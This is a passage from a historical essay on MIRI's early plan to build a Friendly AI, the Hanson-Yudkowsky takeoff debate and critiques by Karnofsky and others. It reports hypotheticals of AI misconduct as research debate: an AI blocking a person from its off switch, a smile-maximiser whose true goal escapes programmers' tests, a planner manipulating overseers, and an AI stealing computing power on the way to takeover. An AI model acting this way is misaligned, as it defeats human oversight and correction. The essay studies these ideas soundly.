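Yudkowsky also said that AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write some, and that admitting he was not ready made his status "drop like a depleted uranium balloon". He was probably right to accept this loss of status, given what he believed. But only a working program could confirm his theory of intelligence, and the institute had now postponed the program indefinitely.

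### A very small team of exceptional people

The institute looked for programmers while the theory was still unfinished. In July 2001 Yudkowsky had explained why he could not just divide the work into modules and hand them out. A loosely attached volunteer might take on a few clearly defined pieces, but the rest would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". He expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

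The institute put its requirements in a document called *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*. It said that some tasks were separate from the deep problems of AI and could be done by "any decent True Hacker". Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) reports that a machine learning researcher described the document as clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman himself at first took the document for a parody of Yudkowsky. Its tone may also have put off suitable candidates. When the institute later advertised visiting fellowships, it warned readers that more than one brilliant and capable person had not contacted it because they doubted they were good enough.

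In May 2004 the team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The institute was trying to raise $10,000, which donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary so that he could continue his research. In March and April it had received $8,600 in one-time gifts, and regular donors had pledged $280 a month. The January 2000 plan had assumed about $100,000 a year just to get started.

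Yudkowsky still had high standards in 2009. When someone asked him online why the institute didn't recruit from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency, he answered, "Not nearly high-end enough." He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, young stars of other kinds and older ones with experience, "as much diversity of genius as I can manage" in a very small group. The professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for talent and speed of learning. He thought nobody could write a job advertisement for such people, and that Less Wrong, the website where he published his essays on rationality, was probably as close as he could get.

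A doctoral student who had met many olympiad contestants disagreed, arguing that solving small, well-defined problems quickly was a different skill from choosing a research direction or building a body of work. Google also employed many brilliant people from the same pool and had far more money to attract them. Another participant concluded that Google was substantially more likely than the institute to develop AGI first. Yudkowsky's approach makes sense if AGI needs only one more deep idea, but it gives up a great deal if the work also needs experience, equipment and many people.

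He still expected the effort to end in a running program. He later told an interviewer that he would study mathematics for at least a year, work on the decision theory of AIs that modify themselves, and then "implement it and run the AI". A later strategy post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, said that preparing to host such a team was a key part of the institute's strategy, but left open whether the institute was the right host.

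### The small projects that wrote code

Other small groups went ahead with their own attempts. In 2001, Goertzel founded Novamente, and Peter Voss, another AGI researcher, founded Adaptive AI. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* named Adaptive AI and OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of Novamente, as attempts to build a seed AI.

Novamente's software combined several learning and reasoning methods around a shared store of knowledge. Its most visible product was a set of virtual pets that learned tricks from the people who played with them. In 2008 Goertzel released much of the code as OpenCog, with sponsorship from the Singularity Institute, where he was director of research. The institute was therefore supporting an AGI project without a finished theory of Friendliness, four years after it adopted a policy against starting such a project itself. Voss's work led to SmartAction,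 which sold automated telephone agents to companies.

Yudkowsky dismissed both efforts. In the 2009 discussion he said that Goertzel and Voss were working on AGI and not on Friendly AI, which he considered a vastly different problem, and that he would be "quite surprised" if either project produced AGI. He argued that writing code was easy but knowing which code to write was hard. Many people had rushed ahead and learned that they did not know what to write, but nobody had worked out what to write that way. He said he already knew he could not write a Friendly AI and did not need to spend five years coding to find out.

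He was right that neither project would produce AGI. The two projects are weak evidence against the small-team scenario, because capable people worked on them for years with ordinary computers and ended up with virtual pets and telephone agents. Someone who thinks insight is the bottleneck can answer that these teams lacked it. But they could say the same of any team that fails, so a run of failures could never settle the matter for them.

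## 2008 to 2013: the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on whether one team could outrun the world

The economist Robin Hanson, who had criticised Moravec's hardware forecast in 1998, looked outside AI to test the small-team scenario, asking how often a small group had used its own inventions to get far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, and again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

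Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both wanted someone to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely a single hand-written AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky took a fast rise to mean one lasting weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score both men's predictions.

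### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions on repeatedly improving them, keeping the main results to itself and using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will suddenly expand and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

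UberTool's plan is recursive self-improvement by a company instead of an AI. People have always used tools to make better tools, and Hanson thought that especially favourable bursts of this usually ended quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly together, and he then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart never said that his team might take over the world, but if a head start on self-improving tools lets a small group pull away, his team had an excellent chance of doing so. It lost most of its funding in the early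 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart had lacked only a few key ideas. He thought that letting Engelbart travel through time to see modern software would have made little difference, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

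Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". A mouse makes a computer easier to use but doesn't change the user's brain. He thought human brains had taken over the world, and Engelbart's team had not, largely because of how quickly each one's output fed back into its own ability to improve. This answer is reasonable, but if only a project that rewrites the minds doing the work counts as a test, then no project in history counts, so Yudkowsky had to look for precedents in biology.

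### What an AI could rewrite

Yudkowsky described both evolution and human thought as optimisation, meaning a search that reliably finds very rare things, such as a working cat or car, among a huge number of useless arrangements. He distinguished what a search produces from the process that does the searching. Evolution produced cats, but cats do nothing to make evolution work better. Science has advanced enormously, but scientists have the same brain parts as the first farmers. Changes to the process itself, such as sex in evolution or writing in human culture, were rare, and Yudkowsky thought each one had started a new epoch.

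A seed AI could also keep changing the process, by rewriting itself. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays 5% a year. An owner who spends the interest collects $500 over a century, and the total grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. An owner who continuously reinvests it ends up with about $14,800, because growth is proportional to the accumulated amount, d*y*/d*t* = *my*.

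Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or "go FOOM". Some existing programs already stalled, such as optimising compilers, which can speed themselves up only once. An AI would improve at a pace people could comfortably watch only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, and he thought it unlikely to pass through such a narrow "keyhole".

One reader objected that *m* can have any value, so the equation has no threshold between slow and fast growth. The reader was right about the equation. The world economy also reinvests its output, and it has grown roughly exponentially without suddenly taking off. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if, as he said, nobody could predict the numbers. He answered that someone who doesn't know an asteroid's exact path can still estimate the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit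 Earth. But astronomers know roughly which paths are possible, and nobody had comparable knowledge of how fast an AI might improve.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery in the brain. The human brain has almost the same areas as a chimpanzee's and is about four times as large. Yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person, and chimpanzees do no science. If a fairly small change in design made that much difference, the first AI project to cross a similar threshold might get far ahead of nearly identical projects.

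In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another in human evolution. Modelling other minds helped our ancestors model their own, which eventually made language possible. Language then led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. An AI could also gain from insights, ideas that make many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A team that found a few of these could do far more than its size would suggest.

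Hanson thought that culture explained the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Language let people pass on what they learned, so their knowledge accumulated, and chimpanzees could not copy the brain changes that had made this possible. Among humans, inventions have spread by imitation as well as conquest. The ape comparison therefore shows what can happen when the losers cannot copy the winner, but not that rival AI projects would be unable to copy the leader.

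Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against more recent history. If changes to how people think drive the largest jumps in growth, writing should help explain the jump that came with farming, and science should help explain the one that came with industry. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large enough. These objections weaken Yudkowsky's account of history more than his forecast, since an AI that can edit its own code would still be new.

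### Ten insights or a million details

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky called the scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen from someone he didn't name (p. 436 of the book). He pictured a team much like the AGI teams of the day. It would make some deep discoveries, combine them with published science, and work in its basement until it had an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

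Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably less than a hundred. He based this on a comparison of what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained with what it left unexplained, and he admitted that the argument was intuitive and hard to quantify. Hanson had argued in 1998 that a small team's chances depended on this number, and it was still in dispute in 2011.

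Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city's layout is inefficient, but few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because New York's value lies in what it already contains. He thought a mind's power likewise comes from its content, the vast number of facts, routines and strategies it holds, much more than from its architecture, or overall design. The AI in the basement would start with almost no content and would have to learn faster than the rest of the world combined.

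Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. The AI he imagined could take much of its content from the internet. It would also run on chips far faster than neurons, and at a million times human speed it would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds.

Hanson pointed out that every other team would have fast chips too. This is one of the best points in the debate, and it applies to many of Yudkowsky's arguments. Speed, easy copying and editable code are good reasons to expect AIs to outrun people, but one AI could outrun all the others only if it had an advantage they lacked.

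Both men cited the work of Douglas Lenat. Lenat had concluded that Eurisko, his self-modifying program, stopped improving because it knew too little, so he began Cyc, an enormous collection of hand-entered knowledge. Hanson took Lenat's conclusion as expert support for the importance of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had been given the knowledge and still hadn't taken off. Hanson said it might need more. Neither program helps much in choosing between the two views, since Hanson could always attribute a system's failure to a lack of knowledge and Yudkowsky could attribute it to a lack of insight.

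Hanson's more useful evidence came from AI's recent record. He wrote after the debate that most successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The latest ones, such as IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, owed much to combining many small contributions, and he thought new architectures deserved little of the credit.

### Leaks, trade and copied researchers

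A team that found the crucial insights would still have to keep its lead. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they need each other's products.

Hanson concluded that gains had become more equal with each major transition because people had found better ways to share innovations. The first humans displaced their relatives almost completely. He estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land and half from neighbours who copied them or had children with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. These are only three events, and Hanson called the evidence useful but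 weak.

Yudkowsky thought AI projects behaved more like species than trading partners, because each wrote most of its own code and used little of what the others had built. He also argued that an organisation could keep secrets if it spent enough money, citing the NSA, the American spy agency, as an example. Hanson replied that software companies move to Silicon Valley knowing that departing employees will take secrets with them, because the companies gain from secrets that leak out of other companies. An isolated team doesn't get this help, so its own discovery must be good enough to make up for it.

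The researcher Carl Shulman gave the local scenario a stronger economic basis. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be brain emulations, detailed scans of real brains running as software. In a guest post, Shulman imagined a project with perhaps thousands of staff that could run an emulation for less than an engineer's wage. The project could then run many copies of its best engineers and have them work on making emulations cheaper.

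Shulman's model has three quantities:

- *s* is the project's stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years.
- *h* is the amount of hardware it has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that it can run on one unit of hardware.

A project's knowledge, *s*, grows at the rate *h* × *e*, where *h* is its hardware and *e* is the rate at which each unit of hardware adds knowledge. *e* rises as knowledge accumulates. Suppose *e* doubles whenever *s* does, and the project has enough hardware to double its knowledge every year. With ten times as much hardware, its knowledge would double about every five weeks. If *e* has stopped rising, the extra hardware still makes research ten times faster, but the research no longer accelerates. Shulman thought knowledge would keep doubling at a steady rate only if *e* depended on *s* in a very particular way, and that a sudden increase in hardware could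 start an explosion.

Shulman expected the hardware to come from a government, which could give the project a large share of the country's server farms and so let it run many millions of copies. He thought it "absurd" to imagine that a private firm could get this far and be left alone. His argument makes it easier to believe that one project could pull far ahead, but the project he describes has a large staff and state backing.

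Hanson answered that the leader's emulations would not be cheap for it to use, because it could have sold every hour they spent on research to a customer at the market price. Shulman replied that the only firm with a cost-effective design would get a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else. The economist James Miller sided with Hanson on one point, arguing that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it needed to catch up. Shulman said this worked only if lenders trusted the legal system to enforce the debt, and that a firm that succeeded might be beyond the reach of any court.

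Miller also wrote a guest post, in which the first emulation is a hugely expensive stunt. A group with $300 million could rent computers instead of buying them, and so use about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The result might think at a tenth of human speed. But everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper, and governments would start spending trillions on a race. Miller feared that the United States and China would each take huge risks with safety to avoid losing it. In this version the world has years of warning and the danger remains. (Hanson complained that Miller and Shulman both assumed people would act as if they were already in a total war.)

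In 2011 Hanson conceded that a local takeoff was possible if the technology had a sharp threshold and one team crossed it first. Brain emulation has such a threshold, because an almost-correct emulation doesn't work at all, but a correct one works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when a team got its model of brain cells right, that team could run a great many emulations at once and gain a large lead. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point.

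### A chain reaction with numbers

After the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of returns on investment, meaning how much additional mental effort an AI gains when it spends mental effort on getting larger, faster or better designed. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and used the first nuclear reactor to explain why small differences in it matter.

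In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round.

If *k* is 0.9994, a thousand neutrons lead to 999.4 in the next round and 998.8 in the one after that, and the reaction dies out. Each starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,667 neutrons, counting itself. If *k* is 1.0006, little more than a tenth of a percent higher, the total has no limit, and the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,156 rounds.

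Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, and then Fermi shut it down. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, when the fragments of a split atom decay. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they were released. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 16,000-fold increase would have taken 1.4 seconds. In a bomb, *k* might be about 2.3. Ten rounds would then multiply the neutrons more than 4,000 times, compared with an increase of 0.6% in Fermi's pile.

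Yudkowsky used the factor to describe three futures for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each improvement is much harder to find than the last. If 1,000 units of mental effort bring a gain equal to their natural logarithm, the AI gains 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AIs gradually take over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed the description.
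- **Explosion (prompt *k* well above 1).** An AI rewrites its software or gets access to far more of the world's existing servers, and it uses each gain immediately to make the next.

A chip factory takes a long time to pay off, and this delay slows growth much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. An AI that can keep improving on existing chips avoids the delay. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as how large they are.

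Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was that evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, it shows that better brains did not become drastically harder for evolution to find, but an AI's programmers, or the AI itself, would search very differently.

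Yudkowsky also said that he was not arguing from the analogy with Fermi's pile. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to make such a calculation for an AI. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in and check which were consistent with human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. This was a better way to continue than exchanging analogies, and researchers returned to such models in the 2020s.

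The comparison does little to settle the main disagreement, because *k* describes a particular pile. All the world's researchers and AIs, sharing their discoveries, might have a *k* above 1 while each project on its own had a *k* below 1. Hanson believed something close to this. Yudkowsky's argument required one project's AI to sustain the reaction by itself before anyone else's did.

### What would have changed their minds

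Hanson said early on that the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky, because economists had tested their ideas about growth on many examples over decades, while Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had largely worked out for himself. Yudkowsky answered that all those examples came from a world run by human brains at human speed. He saw no reason to treat the old pattern of growth as the default if something replaced those brains. Each man was right about part of the scenario, so the burden of proof differs among the six claims.

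1. **Insight is the bottleneck.** The burden was on Yudkowsky, who had only an informal estimate of ten insights. He agreed that the scenario "does go out the window" if nothing can have a better design than the brain, run faster or produce knowledge more quickly. Hanson would have needed evidence of undiscovered insights so powerful that one AI could use them to find more than all the teams who shared their results.
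2. **A few people suffice.** Yudkowsky had to show this too. He said that governments had so far produced "nothing" when they tried to develop AI, but allowed that this might change within a few decades. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a later post, found it puzzling that he thought a group like MIRI could beat Google or the US Defense Department. Neither debater named a result that would have changed his mind about team size.
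3. **Modest hardware suffices.** The burden was again on Yudkowsky, and the debate did little for this claim. He mentioned that an AI might buy or steal computing power once it was running, which doesn't show that a small team could afford to build it. Neither man proposed a test.
4. **The rise is fast.** Here both had something to prove. Hanson himself expected the next great transition to bring an economy that doubled every week to every month, so he couldn't dismiss rapid growth as absurd. According to the summary by Kaj Sotala in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky's analysis ruled out two outcomes. In one, an AI improves itself from a low level to that of a very smart human and then stops. In the other, programmers push an AI from roughly human level to slightly above the smartest humans, and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. Either would have counted against him.
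5. **One project pulls ahead of the world.** This was the centre of the dispute, and Yudkowsky needed to explain why rival AIs would not get hold of the leader's discoveries. A sharp threshold would have moved Hanson, as his concession about emulations shows. Yudkowsky asked for an example of an industry whose members trade secrets with each other and punish anyone who holds back. Hanson answered that secrets leak in every industry, which is a different thing.
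6. **Outsiders get little warning.** Yudkowsky had to show this as well, since Miller had described a path to AI with years of warning. In 2013 Hanson wrote that until people saw "substantial AI self-growth", economics should do most to shape their expectations. This is a sensible rule if AI improves over years. If Yudkowsky was right about the speed, however, the evidence that Hanson was waiting for would appear only a few days or weeks before it was too late to act on it.

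## 2010 to 2013: objections to a charity building AGI, and the end of the plan

Hanson had argued that a small team was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. From 2010, other critics asked whether the Singularity Institute should be trying to do so. The most persistent was Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. GiveWell (2010) called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the discussion, but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

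### What the institute planned in 2011

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. They told him they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI. Once they had finished this and had the right team, the project might cost several million dollars a year.

Part of the groundwork was theoretical, and one of the main questions was how to build a system that keeps modifying its own source code while its overall goal stays constant. Another part was finding people. Yudkowsky was going to an AGI conference at Google that year, hoping to make connections for a Friendly AI team "down the line".

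The institute had far more money than in 2004. It spent about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. But it had no immediate plans for more money, and some of its work had little to do with AI. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and his colleague Michael Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as diet. The institute still aimed to build AGI, but had put it off.

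Karnofsky could not tell whether the institute had the right people. He said that if they had rare insights into AGI, they should be able to use some of them to build something harmless and impressive, such as a speech recognition or translation program. The institute replied that publishing anything of general use for building AGI could work against its mission of getting a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. This answer fits the small-team scenario, because if only a few insights are missing, a good enough translation program might reveal one. But it also meant that the institute gave up the most obvious way to test its ideas.

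### Theory first or experiments first

Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, attacked its order of work in an essay of October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it is Friendly will probably end the human race. He objected that the institute had never carefully argued for this. He accepted that a mind picked at random might well be hostile, but said that nobody builds an AGI that way. He also thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. Before then, researchers could experiment with simpler AGIs, and he expected any useful theory of AGI ethics to come from those experiments.

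Yudkowsky addressed a similar argument in October 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, met Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers. The researchers were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded Anthropic. In the edited transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and it has done so the last 10,000 times its programmers checked. When it becomes superintelligent, it can make smiling faces directly, and it fills the universe with them. The programmers' checks did not reveal its goal because they covered only its behavior under the old conditions.

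Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They expected an AI with such a crude goal to break down long before it became dangerous, because it would constantly have to cope with a changing world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in his example understands the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers have misunderstood the AI. He also doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to a finished system, so he thought its builders would need that level of concern from the start.

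His point about the limits of testing is sound, but how much it matters depends on how fast AI improves. He said himself that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size leading up to superintelligence. If AI improves over years, researchers can learn a good deal from each system about the next, and Goertzel's order of work is the sensible one. In a hard takeoff, they may learn very little about the final system from early experiments.

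### Google Maps instead of a seed AI

Karnofsky also doubted that AGI would come from a seed AI. He debated this for six weeks in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the institute and later invested in AI laboratories. Their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) began with a phone call, which Amodei joined, and continued by email.

Karnofsky wrote that a program can learn chess by trial and error because its programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. General intelligence has no such set of rules. A program worse than people at thinking would need some way to tell whether a change to its own code had improved its thinking in general, and trial and error would seem to require simulating the whole world. He concluded that any program able to improve its own general intelligence without human help was probably an AGI already. This is a strong objection to the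 idea of a seed AI that starts well below human level.

He expected people to work out how human prediction works and run the same method on better hardware. The result could work like Google Maps:

1. It takes a goal from the user.
2. It predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores the outcomes against the goal.
4. It displays the best plan, with tools for examining it, and stops.

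Karnofsky called this a tool. An agent would do the first three steps and then carry out the plan. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI unless someone showed otherwise.

Tallinn replied that turning the tool into an agent would be trivial. Someone would only have to write a short "master" program that keeps querying the tool for the best next action and performs it. One such program might repeatedly query which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competing teams would also be under pressure to have their tools improve themselves, and to cut the time the tools spent waiting for a person. Tallinn argued that Karnofsky's picture would make the institute's work irrelevant only if the first AGI was a tool, it had no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to make another kind of AGI. He put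 the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence.

Karnofsky agreed that someone might misuse such a tool. He called this the most likely "basement AI" scenario, in which switching on an AI a day before anyone else is a decisive advantage, because the tool's owner could use it to design superweapons. He rejected the seed AI but still thought one project might suddenly gain power over everyone else. In his version, the danger came from the owner, and a greedy or malicious owner would have no use for a theory of Friendliness.

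He thought a less dramatic outcome was most likely, in which people working with narrow AI programs would become so good at studying intelligence that they would quickly overtake whatever the institute had worked out by hand. He compared its research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn compared it to defusing a bomb, and thought doing nothing was much worse than working too early. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might be the actions most likely to set it off.

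When Karnofsky made the argument about tools public in 2012, Yudkowsky gave three main answers. First, a team would need much the same experts to build a safe tool as to build a safe agent. Second, people might be unable to check a plan from a superhuman planner. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move, for example, is a search through billions of positions, and a program required to give only explanations that people accept might learn to manipulate them. Third, plenty of software already acted without human approval, such as a car's stability control or a program that trades shares in microseconds.

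Yudkowsky and Tallinn were right that developers would not stop at tools, since the leading AI companies now build agents. Karnofsky was closer to right about how general-purpose AI would arrive. The first widely used systems mostly answered questions, and none had started as a weak program that rewrote its own source code.

### Why this team?

Karnofsky set out his full case in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI first, that it had a formal argument that the AGI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched the AGI on. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, who had pointed out that cryptographers still found mistakes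 in proofs of security after decades of practice. A proof could contain an error or prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky added that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

This objection challenges the central assumption of the build-it-first plan, because Karnofsky thought the outcome would probably be bad for humanity even if the careful group built AGI first. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) largely accepted how hard the problem was and listed further ways to fail. For example, an AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of the world, or the most careful researchers alive might not be clever enough. He said the institute had only ever claimed that its theory could reduce the risk. That is a fair defence if someone careless is otherwise certain to build AGI and tools are no safer, but it is a much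 weaker reason for a charity to build an AGI and turn it on.

Karnofsky also thought the whole scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI, which the institute had not publicly argued for. A reader commenting on the reply reported Muehlhauser as saying that the strategy did not depend on a hard takeoff. Another reader answered that this left out more important assumptions, including the size of the team that AGI would require, since a nonprofit was unlikely to get the resources if it took thousands of people. Muehlhauser still held the old view that little hardware was needed. When someone asked why governments couldn't ban dangerous AI research as they restrict nuclear weapons, he wrote that such research needed only "a few computers".

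Karnofsky's other objections were about the institute itself. It aimed to develop Friendliness theory and AI before anyone else could develop AI, yet its core staff seemed to spend more of their time on blog posts and rationality training. It had published little and had few impressive endorsements. It seemed to believe that its people were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, someone stole $118,803 from it.

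Muehlhauser conceded much of this. After reading a draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said the institute was making comprehensive changes. It was also hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could eventually audit it. He did not concede that tools made Friendliness research pointless, or that donors should withhold their money.

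### From building AGI to mathematics

In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky distinguished three missions the institute might have: assembling a team to build a Friendly AGI, developing a theory that another team could build into its own AGI, or doing whatever would reduce the risk. Muehlhauser replied that he understood why people thought the team was specifically about building a self-improving agent, but that this was just one approach. Building such an agent had been the institute's stated mission in 2000.

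The institute then gave up much of its other work. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, which taught courses on new technologies, and the following month it renamed itself MIRI. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the rationality training. Muehlhauser later said that at the beginning of 2013 he had changed his mind and decided that MIRI should focus on technical research instead of research on strategy.

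In practice this meant workshops on mathematical problems. One was the Löbian obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem in logic. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove the general statement that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acts only on what it can prove therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons by the same rules, even if the successor is no worse than itself. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, though he did not claim that it would necessarily be an obstacle to building AI. He found such precise problems extremely hard to produce. By MIRI's (2014) summary, he thought the institute had to get a problem half or even 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone else.

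Another problem was how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. If an AI's goal is to build the highest possible stack of red blocks, being switched off would leave the stack lower, so it has a reason to block a person's hand from reaching the off button. Steinhardt suggested having it maximise the stack's height on the condition that it always shuts down when it receives the shutdown signal. He agreed that such an AI would still block the hand, because it would not have to shut down if the signal never arrived.

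MIRI could publish this kind of research for anyone to use, but at the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky said he had never held out much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. Civilisation wasn't making AI friendly, he said, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it had to happen in a project far more concerned with safety than any he could see. He also guessed that only 10% of the work on a Friendly AI was about its values. The other 90% was building the rest of the AI rigorously enough for those values to survive self-improvement, so most of a complete solution would be a design for an AGI.

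Karnofsky told him that the problem was too big for "Eliezer and his like self-crafted team" and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. Muehlhauser said people often asked how a nonprofit team could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and he called the objection "quite reasonable." Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms. He said he would like the idea of an academic field much better if he could see how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

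Muehlhauser made a more damaging concession when he said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, very different from a system designed for safety. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that a careless project would save little time by skipping Friendliness. If the careless route was now much faster, a careful team had little chance of being first. Neither man seems to have expected that route to be neural networks. When Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

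As of October 2013, MIRI had postponed building AGI and no longer insisted on doing it alone, but it had not given up the aim. After MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, its employee Rob Bensinger said more definitely that MIRI was not in the business of building AGI, and distinguished its own strategy from what it wanted some group in the world to do. From 2018, however, MIRI kept much of its new research undisclosed.

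## 2010 to 2026: the build-it-first idea at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

While MIRI was putting off AGI, DeepMind (founded in London in 2010), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic (San Francisco, 2021) set out to build it. Their reason was close to MIRI's: someone was going to build AGI anyway, so it should be people who took the danger seriously. They trained neural networks without waiting for a theory of Friendliness, and expected to learn about safety from each system they built, much as Goertzel had recommended.

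### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Legg's doctoral thesis on defining machine intelligence had already won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to his speaker biography at TEDAI San Francisco. He had also questioned Yudkowsky's theory-first approach in a 2008 comment.

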